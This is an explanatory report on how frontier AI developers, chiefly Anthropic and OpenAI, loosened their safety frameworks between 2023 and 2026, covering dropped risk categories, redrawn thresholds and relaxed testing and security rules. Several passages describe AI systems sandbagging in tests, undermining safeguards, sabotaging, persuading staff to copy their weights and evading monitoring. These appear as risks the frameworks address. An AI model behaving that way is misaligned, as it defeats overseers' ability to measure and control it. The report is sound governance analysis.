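# How frontier AI developers loosened their safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

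## What a safety framework promises and what counts as loosening it

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will handle the most severe risks from its own models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It applies to "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI have also published frameworks. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

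Developers wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily and can rewrite them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute for AI governance, counts the frameworks among the foundations of three later laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets the developer define the thresholds inside it. A company's obligations to the public therefore still depend heavily on the current wording of its own framework.

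### The parts in working order

Suppose a developer has almost finished training a model called Wren. Wren is invented, but the rules that apply to it here come from real frameworks.

A safety framework lists the kinds of severe harm it covers, called risk categories. METR found that the three most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's list also included harmful manipulation, while Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. If Wren could sway voters on a large scale, Google DeepMind's framework would require an assessment of that ability, but Meta's would not.

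Within a category such as biological weapons, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic set one at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. OpenAI's comparable "High" threshold is meaningful help to a novice, measured against the tools available in 2021. Absolute risk is all the risk a model poses, while marginal risk is only what it adds to the risk from models already available. The choice of baseline matters because Wren may appear to add a lot of risk compared with the tools of 2021 but none compared with last month's best rival model.

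The developer then needs more than a single written exam to determine whether Wren has reached the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reports, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate work on acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. Testers also have to bring out everything the model can do, which the field calls elicitation. A model that refuses a dangerous question during the test may well answer it once somebody has trained the refusals away, so testing without proper elicitation can understate the danger. Only seven of the twelve frameworks dealt with elicitation. Suppose novices working with Wren plan most of a weapons protocol correctly, while novices with a search engine do not, and the developer concludes that Wren has reached the threshold.

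That conclusion triggers the required safeguards. Some guard against misuse by customers, and others against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic grades its sets of safeguards as AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-3, the set for this threshold, includes classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content), access controls for trusted users, bounties for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls. At OpenAI, a model at the "High" level needs its safeguards before release, and a model at the higher "Critical" level also needs them during development. A promise that ties safeguards to a threshold is an if-then commitment: if Wren can do this, then these protections must be in place. Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy in those terms in its announcement of the RSP's third version.

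Now suppose the developer has built Wren's classifiers, but its own testers get past them in an afternoon. Under a pause commitment, the developer promises to delay release, or to stop training, until the safeguards work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) began with such a promise, a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Without a pause commitment, the earlier steps do little to constrain the developer, since it can release Wren even if the safeguards fail.

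Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision on these matters to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, see the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role. Outside reviewers, where the company uses them, publish comments but cannot veto the decision. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

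These rulings can be close. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. In its August 2026 risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. In November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but they show that a threshold that looks numerical still leaves much room for judgement.

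### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. According to GovAI, Anthropic set out the safeguards each capability level would require and committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024.

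In the same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting, and four more joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. These promises repeat the if-then commitment and the pause commitment. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so under the wording it could raise one and still keep its promises.

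METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list from before December 2025, names seven signatories that had not yet published a framework, including Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and NVIDIA. NVIDIA had published one by that December.

Anthropic and OpenAI both described their frameworks as living documents, so revising them does not by itself break a promise. The dates below for Anthropic and OpenAI come from their own documents. The dates for Google DeepMind's version 3.0, and for Meta and xAI, come from METR's survey of the frameworks in force in December 2025.

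| Developer | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSP 1.0 | 19 September 2023 |
| Anthropic | RSP 2.0 | 15 October 2024 |
| Anthropic | RSP 2.1 | 31 March 2025 |
| Anthropic | RSP 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| Anthropic | RSP 3.0 | 24 February 2026 |
| Anthropic | RSP 3.1 | 2 April 2026 |
| Anthropic | RSP 3.2 | 29 April 2026 |
| Anthropic | RSP 3.3 | 26 May 2026 |
| Anthropic | RSP 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
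| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, first version | May 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | in force December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | in force December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (Draft) | before December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | in force December 2025 |

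Zinner was still citing version 3.4 as Anthropic's policy on 12 November 2026. The company was considering a further update that month, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. Developers publish separate compliance documents to satisfy laws, and keep their voluntary frameworks alongside them. OpenAI (2026) published one such document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May.

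Anthropic issued five versions of its framework in less than five months of 2026, whereas OpenAI issued its second version sixteen months after its first. But the number of versions is a poor guide to whether they loosened the framework. In version 3.2, for instance, Anthropic only gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust regular briefings and more say over outside reviews.

### Comparing two texts

A revision loosens a framework if it allows the developer to do something the old version ruled out, or to omit something the old version required. One can check this by applying both versions to the same case. For example, if the developer had to hold back Wren, with its leaky classifiers, under the old version but may release it under the new one, the revision is a loosening. This is true even if the developer still chooses to hold Wren back.

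Much of the comparison depends on the exact wording of the frameworks. The xAI framework that METR surveyed outlined thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", a promise it can hardly break. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" regardless of what its competitors do. A developer loosens its framework when it moves a safeguard from what it says it will do to what it recommends for everyone, even if it keeps the safeguard running as before.

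Some changes are harder to classify. Earlier editions of Anthropic's policy listed specific controls for each safety level. Anthropic found a fixed list "overly rigid", so for future models it now prefers to describe the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. A demanding argument could require more than the list did. But a developer that can make its argument without one of the listed controls may now omit that control, which is a loosening under the definition above.

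Breaking a rule is different from loosening it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month interval in its policy ended (Anthropic, 2026). This was a small breach of a rule that still applied, and anyone could hold the lapse against the company. In a new version of the policy that same month, Anthropic loosened the rule by lengthening the interval to six months. A five-month gap between tests would have been two months late under the old policy but was within the limit under the new one.

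Anthropic said that testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing better, and it may well have been right. Calling a change a loosening describes what the developer may now do, and leaves open whether the old rule was worth keeping. But the difference between a loosening and a breach matters to anyone reading the record, because a company that rewrites a rule after missing it will look fully compliant from then on.

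Other edits change no duty. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, as it already was under February's version 3.0. Another edit in 3.1 is harder to classify. Readers could have taken the 3.0 threshold for automated AI research to mean a doubling in the pace of AI progress or a doubling in the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic specified the pace of progress. Anthropic describes this on its updates page as no significant change of substance, but acknowledges in the policy's changelog that it "involves some substantive changes". The company also notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress, so a model would probably reach the productivity threshold sooner. The clarification was therefore a loosening for readers who had understood the threshold to mean productivity, though Anthropic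 says it had always meant the pace of progress.

A single revision can also loosen one part of a framework and tighten another. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share its fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who held regular clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share them with only 200 employees, though the rest still get a minimally redacted copy. The same version also requires Anthropic to disclose, at a high level, each redaction it makes to the public report. Whether 3.4 is looser than 3.3 overall depends on how one weighs what employees can see against what the public can see, and there is no obvious way to compare the two.

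OpenAI's April 2025 revision also received a mixed early review. The forum essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the revision deals much better with the risk that a model used inside the company pursues goals of its own. But it also says the framework specifies so little about how much assurance safeguards must provide that it "isn't much of a commitment".

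## Risk categories and thresholds that were dropped or downgraded

In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI also shortened the list of dangers it promised to track. The first version covered four: cyberattacks, persuasion, "model autonomy" (acting, copying itself or doing AI research without human help), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI graded each as Low, Medium, High or Critical. It could release a model only if the model scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored High or lower.

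OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. The company dropped persuasion as a category, removed the two lower risk levels, and moved several other dangers to a new list of "Research Categories".

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI defined four risk levels for persuasion. A Low model was about as persuasive as a poor article. A Medium model matched an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A High model was influential enough to be a "country-wide change agent" and dramatically affect elections, and a Critical model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. If a model scored High, OpenAI had to withhold it until safeguards lowered the score to Medium, and secure its weights against thieves such as foreign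 disinformation groups.

Under the 2025 text, no persuasion score can hold Wren back. OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping persuasion. It argued that many of the problems need a response from society, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. It also said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for a tracked risk, which must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these five criteria persuasion fails. It pointed to its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the 2023 definition was almost the same, and OpenAI had included persuasion under it.

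OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle this risk through the Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may well catch a propaganda campaign, but none of them makes a release depend on a test result. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that the company would stop assessing models for this risk before release.

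Several people who spoke to Goldman and Kahn criticised OpenAI's decision. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake while language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said the danger of AI persuasion depends on the audience and could be grave for children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading a risk just as their systems approached it. But a safety researcher at another organisation, who asked to remain anonymous, thought OpenAI could reasonably rely on its terms of service, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon.

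*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that much of the answer to persuasion risks has to come from society, but objects that OpenAI did not keep persuasion even as a Research Category. The essay says that covering persuasion was one of the first framework's strengths and that rivals' frameworks did not cover it.

Removing persuasion also affected tests that had little to do with politics. In 2023 OpenAI put deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or secrets) under persuasion. Its sample tests included whether a model could write a phishing email that got employees to hand over login details, and whether it could persuade staff to copy the model's weights to a new location. OpenAI kept part of this in its Research Categories, which list deception under "Undermining Safeguards" and social engineering under "Long-range Autonomy".

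### Later evidence on persuasion

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities published a study of what makes chatbots persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes three experiments with more than 76,000 participants, 19 models and over 700 political issues. In June 2026, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) reported a harder test, which set AI models against people who persuade for a living or for sport. The models used the approach that had worked best in the earlier study, supplying as much information as possible.

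The researchers ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, as well as models from Anthropic, Google and xAI.

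| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent an average of about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their results did not improve by a statistically significant amount, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

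In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence.

On OpenAI's 2023 scale, these models are past Medium. That level was defined by comparison with a conversation with a typical person, and the AI moved opinions by almost three times as much as randomly recruited laypeople did. OpenAI's sample scorecard for a Medium model included a donations test, in which the hypothetical model did no better than humans. It is harder to say whether the models had reached High, because that level described a country-wide change agent and OpenAI never explained how to measure one. The models are nowhere near Critical, which involved persuading people to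 act against their own interest, because giving away part of a £1 bonus hardly meets that description.

So under the old text, OpenAI would at least have had to decide whether its models were High and, if they were, find safeguards. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a restriction that could serve as one. When they limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Limiting speed and length would therefore remove much of the AI's advantage, but it would also make the product worse for everyone else, and an AI as persuasive as a coached champion would still be well above Medium.

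The study is evidence against the view that persuasion cannot be measured. It does less to undermine OpenAI's wish for tests that keep pace with frequent releases, because the experiments needed thousands of participants and took seven months. The best evidence on OpenAI's side came in September 2026, when the researchers surveyed participants again. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. Neither had any detectable effect on a new donation decision. Harm that mostly wears off is hard to call "irremediable". But to affect an election, persuasion need only last until polling day, and the follow-up does not show how quickly the effect faded in the first months.

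The evidence is also limited because the participants were paid volunteers talking by text to strangers, whereas a campaign would struggle to hold anyone's attention for 15 minutes. But false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. None of this shows that persuasion could kill thousands of people, so OpenAI could defend leaving it off the tracked list under its own criteria. Leaving it off the research list is much harder to defend, because OpenAI created that list for dangers whose threat models and tests still need work.

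Google DeepMind instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's revision. OpenAI brought the subject back in May 2026 in its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, among four risk categories. But OpenAI sets three capability tiers for cyberattacks and none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

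### The levels and thresholds OpenAI redrew

OpenAI said it removed Low and Medium because neither had played an operational part in its work. That is fair for Low, which carried no requirements, but Medium had been the highest risk level at which a model could be released. For CBRN weapons, Medium meant that the model, with safeguards on, gave meaningful help only to people who were already experts. Now OpenAI may release a High model once management decides that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The new standard can take account of safeguards such as user monitoring, which can make a model safer without lowering its score on any test. But it no longer includes a written limit on the risk level of the safeguarded model.

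OpenAI also changed the thresholds. In 2023, it rated a model High if the model helped an expert develop any novel CBRN threat, reasoning that even a weak threat was a sign of worse to come. The 2025 version counts help to experts only at the Critical level, and only for "highly dangerous" novel threats. A model that helped a biologist design a new but feeble pathogen would have been High in 2023, but that help alone would cross no threshold today. Enabling anyone, even someone untrained, to make a known CBRN weapon was Critical in 2023 and is now High, so OpenAI doesn't need to have safeguards against misuse in place until it releases the model.

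OpenAI's top threshold for cyberattacks, Critical, became stricter. In 2023, a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" to reach it. Now a model has to do so only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which would happen sooner. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still expresses moderate concern about the new thresholds, especially the cyber ones.

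By contrast, OpenAI raised its Critical threshold for AI research. In 2023, a model was Critical if it could do such research entirely on its own, for example by finding and validating a way to double computing efficiency. In 2025, OpenAI defined Critical as either a superhuman research agent or the ability to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. A model could meet the 2023 definition long before it met the 2025 one.

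The framework includes responses for the Research Categories, but OpenAI labels them all as "potential". If OpenAI suspects that a model is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose in tests), it could use testing that overcomes this or assume the worst plausible score. If a model that is High in a tracked category can also undermine its safeguards, those safeguards should still hold up. None of the five Research Categories has a threshold that stops a release by itself.

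Nuclear and radiological weapons are now on this list. OpenAI reasoned that building a working nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge and fissile material, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons, and it suggests consulting the US government on stronger safeguards if a model is found to have a dangerous ability in this area. The difficulty of getting fissile material is a good reason to expect few models to cross a nuclear threshold, but a weaker reason to have no threshold. It also applies poorly to radiological weapons, which don't need a nuclear explosion.

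### Replication and loss of control

Both companies also downgraded autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human support. Anthropic did so first, in October 2024, by turning the threshold into a "checkpoint". Its 2023 policy had required stricter safeguards for models with this ability. After the change, Anthropic would run more tests on a model that reached the checkpoint and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but it would no longer have to put them in place.

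Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold so that it would have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that replication at the level it first described did not require ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's changelog contains no test results or analysis for this conclusion that a reader could check.

In the same version, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, reasoning that such models could make AI progress too fast for the company to evaluate. In March 2025 it split this threshold into two levels, the full automation of entry-level AI research and a dramatic acceleration of progress. The new threshold arguably addresses a more serious danger than the one it replaced, which covered models that could copy themselves onto rented servers, because a model that speeds up AI research means that models will reach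 every other threshold sooner.

OpenAI's first framework had been stricter on replication than Anthropic's. It rated a model that could survive and replicate profitably "in the wild" as Critical, so development could not continue without sufficient safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI made replication a Research Category because it considered the threat models too immature. Its listed response is to make replication a Tracked Category, but it would then still have to write a threshold and decide on safeguards.

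Developers have since added related risks to other documents. OpenAI's compliance document sets three tiers for loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model in the top tier can work for long periods without supervision and evade monitoring, and might gather resources despite active resistance. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. Meta added provisions on loss of control to its framework in 2026.

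### Anthropic's categories before and after February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy completely in February 2026, and the list of thresholds changed with it.

| Danger | RSP 2.2 (May 2025) | RSP 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, lower threshold | Help with CBRN weapons for people with basic technical training | The same kind of help, for chemical and biological weapons only |
| Weapons, upper threshold | Substantial help to the CBRN programmes of moderately resourced states | Help to groups such as expert-backed teams, for chemical or biological weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 |
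| AI research, lower threshold | Full automation of entry-level research | None |
| AI research, upper threshold | Dramatic acceleration of progress | Two years of progress in one |
| Replication | Checkpoint for further tests | None |
| Sabotage by the model | No threshold of its own | Added |
| Cyberattacks | None on record | None |

Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds in version 3.0 of its framework. The changelog does not mention the removal, but describes the version as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to Anthropic's announcement. The broadest threshold could still cover these weapons indirectly, because it applies to models that dramatically accelerate research in fields that matter for international security and lists weapons development as an example. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research under that threshold. It can discuss nuclear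 risks in its regular risk reports, but version 3.0 does not require it to.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, which is unusual in the industry. But Anthropic's changelog shows no cyber threshold added or removed in any earlier revision, so this appears to be a long-standing gap rather than a removal.

A model might reach the new upper weapons threshold sooner than the old one, because an expert-backed team is a weaker actor than a state, or later, because the harm has to be much greater. Anthropic revised this threshold again in May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". The safeguards attached to it clearly became weaker. When Anthropic introduced the threshold in 2025, it said that reaching it would require protections beyond ASL-3. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use,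 and leaves the higher standard to its recommendations for the industry.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for AI research, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a case that it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework took effect without that threshold, and the timing invites suspicion. Anthropic says in the new version that earlier and more easily measured thresholds for AI research might be sensible.

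The new sabotage threshold weakens the suspicion, because it may well take effect earlier than the threshold it replaced. It applies to models with only moderate autonomy, and covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily, gives access to sensitive assets, and could not trust if they turned out to have harmful aims. Anthropic had also already published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, without waiting for the old threshold to require one.

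### Duties lost and duties moved

OpenAI no longer has any duty to delay a launch because of persuasion risks, though it can still punish misuse under its usage rules. It also dropped its duty on replication, at least until it writes a new threshold. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it still intends to respond but is no longer obliged to hold back a model at a stated level. On replication, Anthropic first dropped its duty to apply stricter safeguards, then its duty to run the extra tests that had replaced them. It also no longer has a threshold that obliges it to guard against nuclear or radiological weapons, although its usage policy and existing classifiers may still block such requests.

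Anthropic used to have to make a case about a model's own goals. That requirement is now part of the sabotage threshold, and Anthropic addresses it in its risk reports. OpenAI moved its tests for deception to its research list, and they are no longer tied to a release decision. OpenAI kept only part of its Medium ceiling. It must still have safeguards before it releases a dangerous model, but it now decides case by case how good they have to be.

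## Testing and security requirements that were relaxed

A capability threshold protects people only if the developer notices when its model crosses it and then applies strong enough safeguards. Anthropic changed its rules on testing and safeguards in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, and OpenAI changed its rules in April 2025. Most of the changes look technical, and some had good reasons.

### Anthropic's safety buffer

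Serious tests take a long time, so Anthropic could test a model in training only at intervals, and the model might become dangerous between tests. In its first policy, Anthropic therefore promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It also aimed to design its tests so that a model would trigger them early, with a sixfold "safety buffer" before the point of real concern.

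Suppose Wren will become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, Wren sets off the tests at 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests Wren at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests it again at four times that amount, 396 units. Wren sets off the tests, and Anthropic can stop training well short of 600. With a threefold buffer, Wren would set off the tests only at 200 units. Anthropic could test it at 199, find nothing, and not test it again until 796, when it was already dangerous. So the buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests, and the extra room let training continue while the testers worked.

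In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but removed the fixed buffer. It now had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances, and to forecast informally how much the model's results would improve before the next full assessment. Anthropic said the science of testing was too immature to specify the buffer's size precisely. In a review published with the new version, it admitted that it had not explicitly designed its earlier tests in one area to provide the sixfold buffer, because it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques.

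Anthropic had a fair reason to change the old buffer rule, since it did not know how to follow it. But the old figure gave outsiders something definite to ask about. Under the 2024 text, a model must be "sufficiently" far below a threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what is sufficient. If a model is only just below, the officer may, but need not, limit further training to less than a fourfold increase, which would serve much of the old buffer's purpose.

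### How hard and how often to test

The 2023 policy also fixed how much extra work on a model Anthropic had to account for when judging what the model could do. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could reach a dangerous ability after extra work costing less than 1% of what it cost to train. For a model that cost $100 million to train, Anthropic had to consider what someone could get it to do with just under $1 million of better prompts, software tools and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples).

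In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the threshold of one percent of training cost with a general duty to match the resources of a realistic attacker. At a minimum, its testers would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Anthropic said that specific methods can go out of date as research advances. The new rule's demands depend on the assumed attacker, which for Anthropic was a moderately resourced group without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. One percent of training cost rises as models become more expensive, but such a group's budget may not, so the new rule could well require less for the most expensive models.

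Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. This matters because a model can become more capable after its main training ends, as people find better prompts or connect it to new tools. Anthropic had no way to measure these gains, so it counted calendar time. Under the new rule, it starts a full assessment after six months of such gains and should ideally finish within about a month, so gains could build up for about seven months before it reached a decision. A fourfold increase in effective compute still triggers an assessment sooner, and the Responsible Scaling Officer can call for one at any time.

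Anthropic also disclosed in the review that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and began to track such gaps. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its compliance. As with the missed testing deadline, Anthropic relaxed its rules on elicitation and the buffer in the version of its framework that came with the admission.

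But the same version made one testing rule stricter. The 2023 policy relied on tests chosen in advance. For example, Anthropic listed five sample tasks to judge whether a model showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, including writing a simple worm that spreads to unprotected computers. A model met the threshold if it completed at least half of the tasks, with ten tries at each. From October 2024, Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, and otherwise treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic could now choose its own tests without the board's prior approval, but doubt about the results counted against releasing a model under the weaker safeguards.

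### Looser descriptions of the safeguards

The October 2024 version also removed two kinds of attack from the ASL-2 security standard, which applied to all of Anthropic's models at the time. One was distillation, in which someone sends a model a great many questions and trains a copycat on the answers. The other was "scaled attacks", a broader term for large-scale abuse. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to monitor for such abuse. It said it dropped the promise because models under ASL-2 had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds. If that is right, a copy of such a model would not be catastrophic either. Anthropic may well have kept monitoring, since it also has a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its models, but its safety framework no longer required it to.

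Anthropic rewrote the ASL-3 standards more thoroughly, replacing many specific measures with descriptions of what the safeguards should achieve, so that it could adapt the measures as it learned more.

| ASL-3 safeguard | September 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by experts to get past the safeguards | Anthropic expects at least many dozens of hours per topic | No set number of hours; attackers must be highly unlikely to succeed consistently |
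| Records of questions and answers | At least 30 days | As long as necessary |
| Repair of a newly found weakness | Prompt, for example within half the time in which a catastrophe could realistically occur | Prompt enough that the weakness does not meaningfully help an attacker |
| Use inside the company | Automated detection, with at least 30 days of monitored logs | A combination of access controls and monitoring |

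The 2024 text would require keeping records for longer if 30 days turned out to be too short to trace an attack. But a company or an auditor can check whether records have been kept for 30 days, while two honest auditors might disagree about how long is necessary.

The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts that it is hard to specify exact safeguards in advance. But it objects that the new text no longer constrains Anthropic much, and that other companies could adopt it without becoming safe. It argues that the decision procedure becomes very important when there are fewer fixed requirements, and that this procedure amounts to little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding. The post says strong outside auditing would have been better.

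It does praise Anthropic for describing its ASL-3 plans separately from the policy. Anthropic planned to use classifiers to check answers as the model produced them, require several people to approve access to the weights, and plant fake model weights in its systems to catch intruders. These descriptions are more detailed than anything in the policy, but Anthropic labelled them "non-binding".

### The promise to define the next level first

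The 2023 policy defined safeguards only up to ASL-3. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so that it would never train a model without knowing what to look for next. The definition would list the dangerous abilities and the tests that would give early warning of them. Anthropic promised to do the same for each later level.

In version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped this promise. According to the changelog, thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, so the old approach would add needless complexity. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. This has a weaker effect on timing, because Anthropic previously had to finish the work before it could continue training, whereas now the move to stronger safeguards prompts the work.

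Readers could easily have missed the change. Anthropic states plainly in the policy's changelog that it had decided not to keep the commitment. But its online summary of version 2.1 describes "minor updates" and mentions the new promise without the one it replaced.

The omission attracted attention in May, when Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a report in the AI newsletter Obsolete, argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that Anthropic had changed how its safety levels worked in October 2024. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy defined thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete updated the article to include this response and to clarify that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the web page, discussed the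 change. But it maintained that the original promise had also covered detailed warning tests, which the current policy lacked.

Both sides had a point. Anthropic had done part of what it promised in 2023, because it added thresholds for stronger safeguards in March, before it released the model in May. It also said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards, which it could hardly have done without some kind of test. But a developer that designs a test after seeing what its model can do may be tempted, even unintentionally, to choose one that the model will not set off, which is a reason to write tests down before training.

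### Insiders and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's most disputed security change came in version 2.2, on 14 May 2025. The ASL-3 security standard requires the company to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal a model's weights. In October 2024, Anthropic listed the attackers this covered, including organised cybercriminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and its own employees. A footnote excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working secretly for a foreign government. Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

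Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The standard no longer required protection against a skilled employee who wanted to steal the weights and sell them, as it had on 13 May.

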